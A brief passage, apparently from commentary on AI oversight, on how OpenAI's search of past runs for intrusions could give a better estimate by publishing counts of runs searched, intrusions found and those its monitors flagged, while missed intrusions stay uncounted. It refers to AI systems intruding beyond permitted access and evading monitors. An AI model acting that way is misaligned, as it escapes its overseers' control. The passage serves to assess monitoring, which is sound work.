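OpenAI's search through past runs could provide a better estimate if the company published how many runs it searched, how many contained an intrusion, and how many of those its monitors had flagged at the time. The estimate would still leave out any intrusions the search missed.
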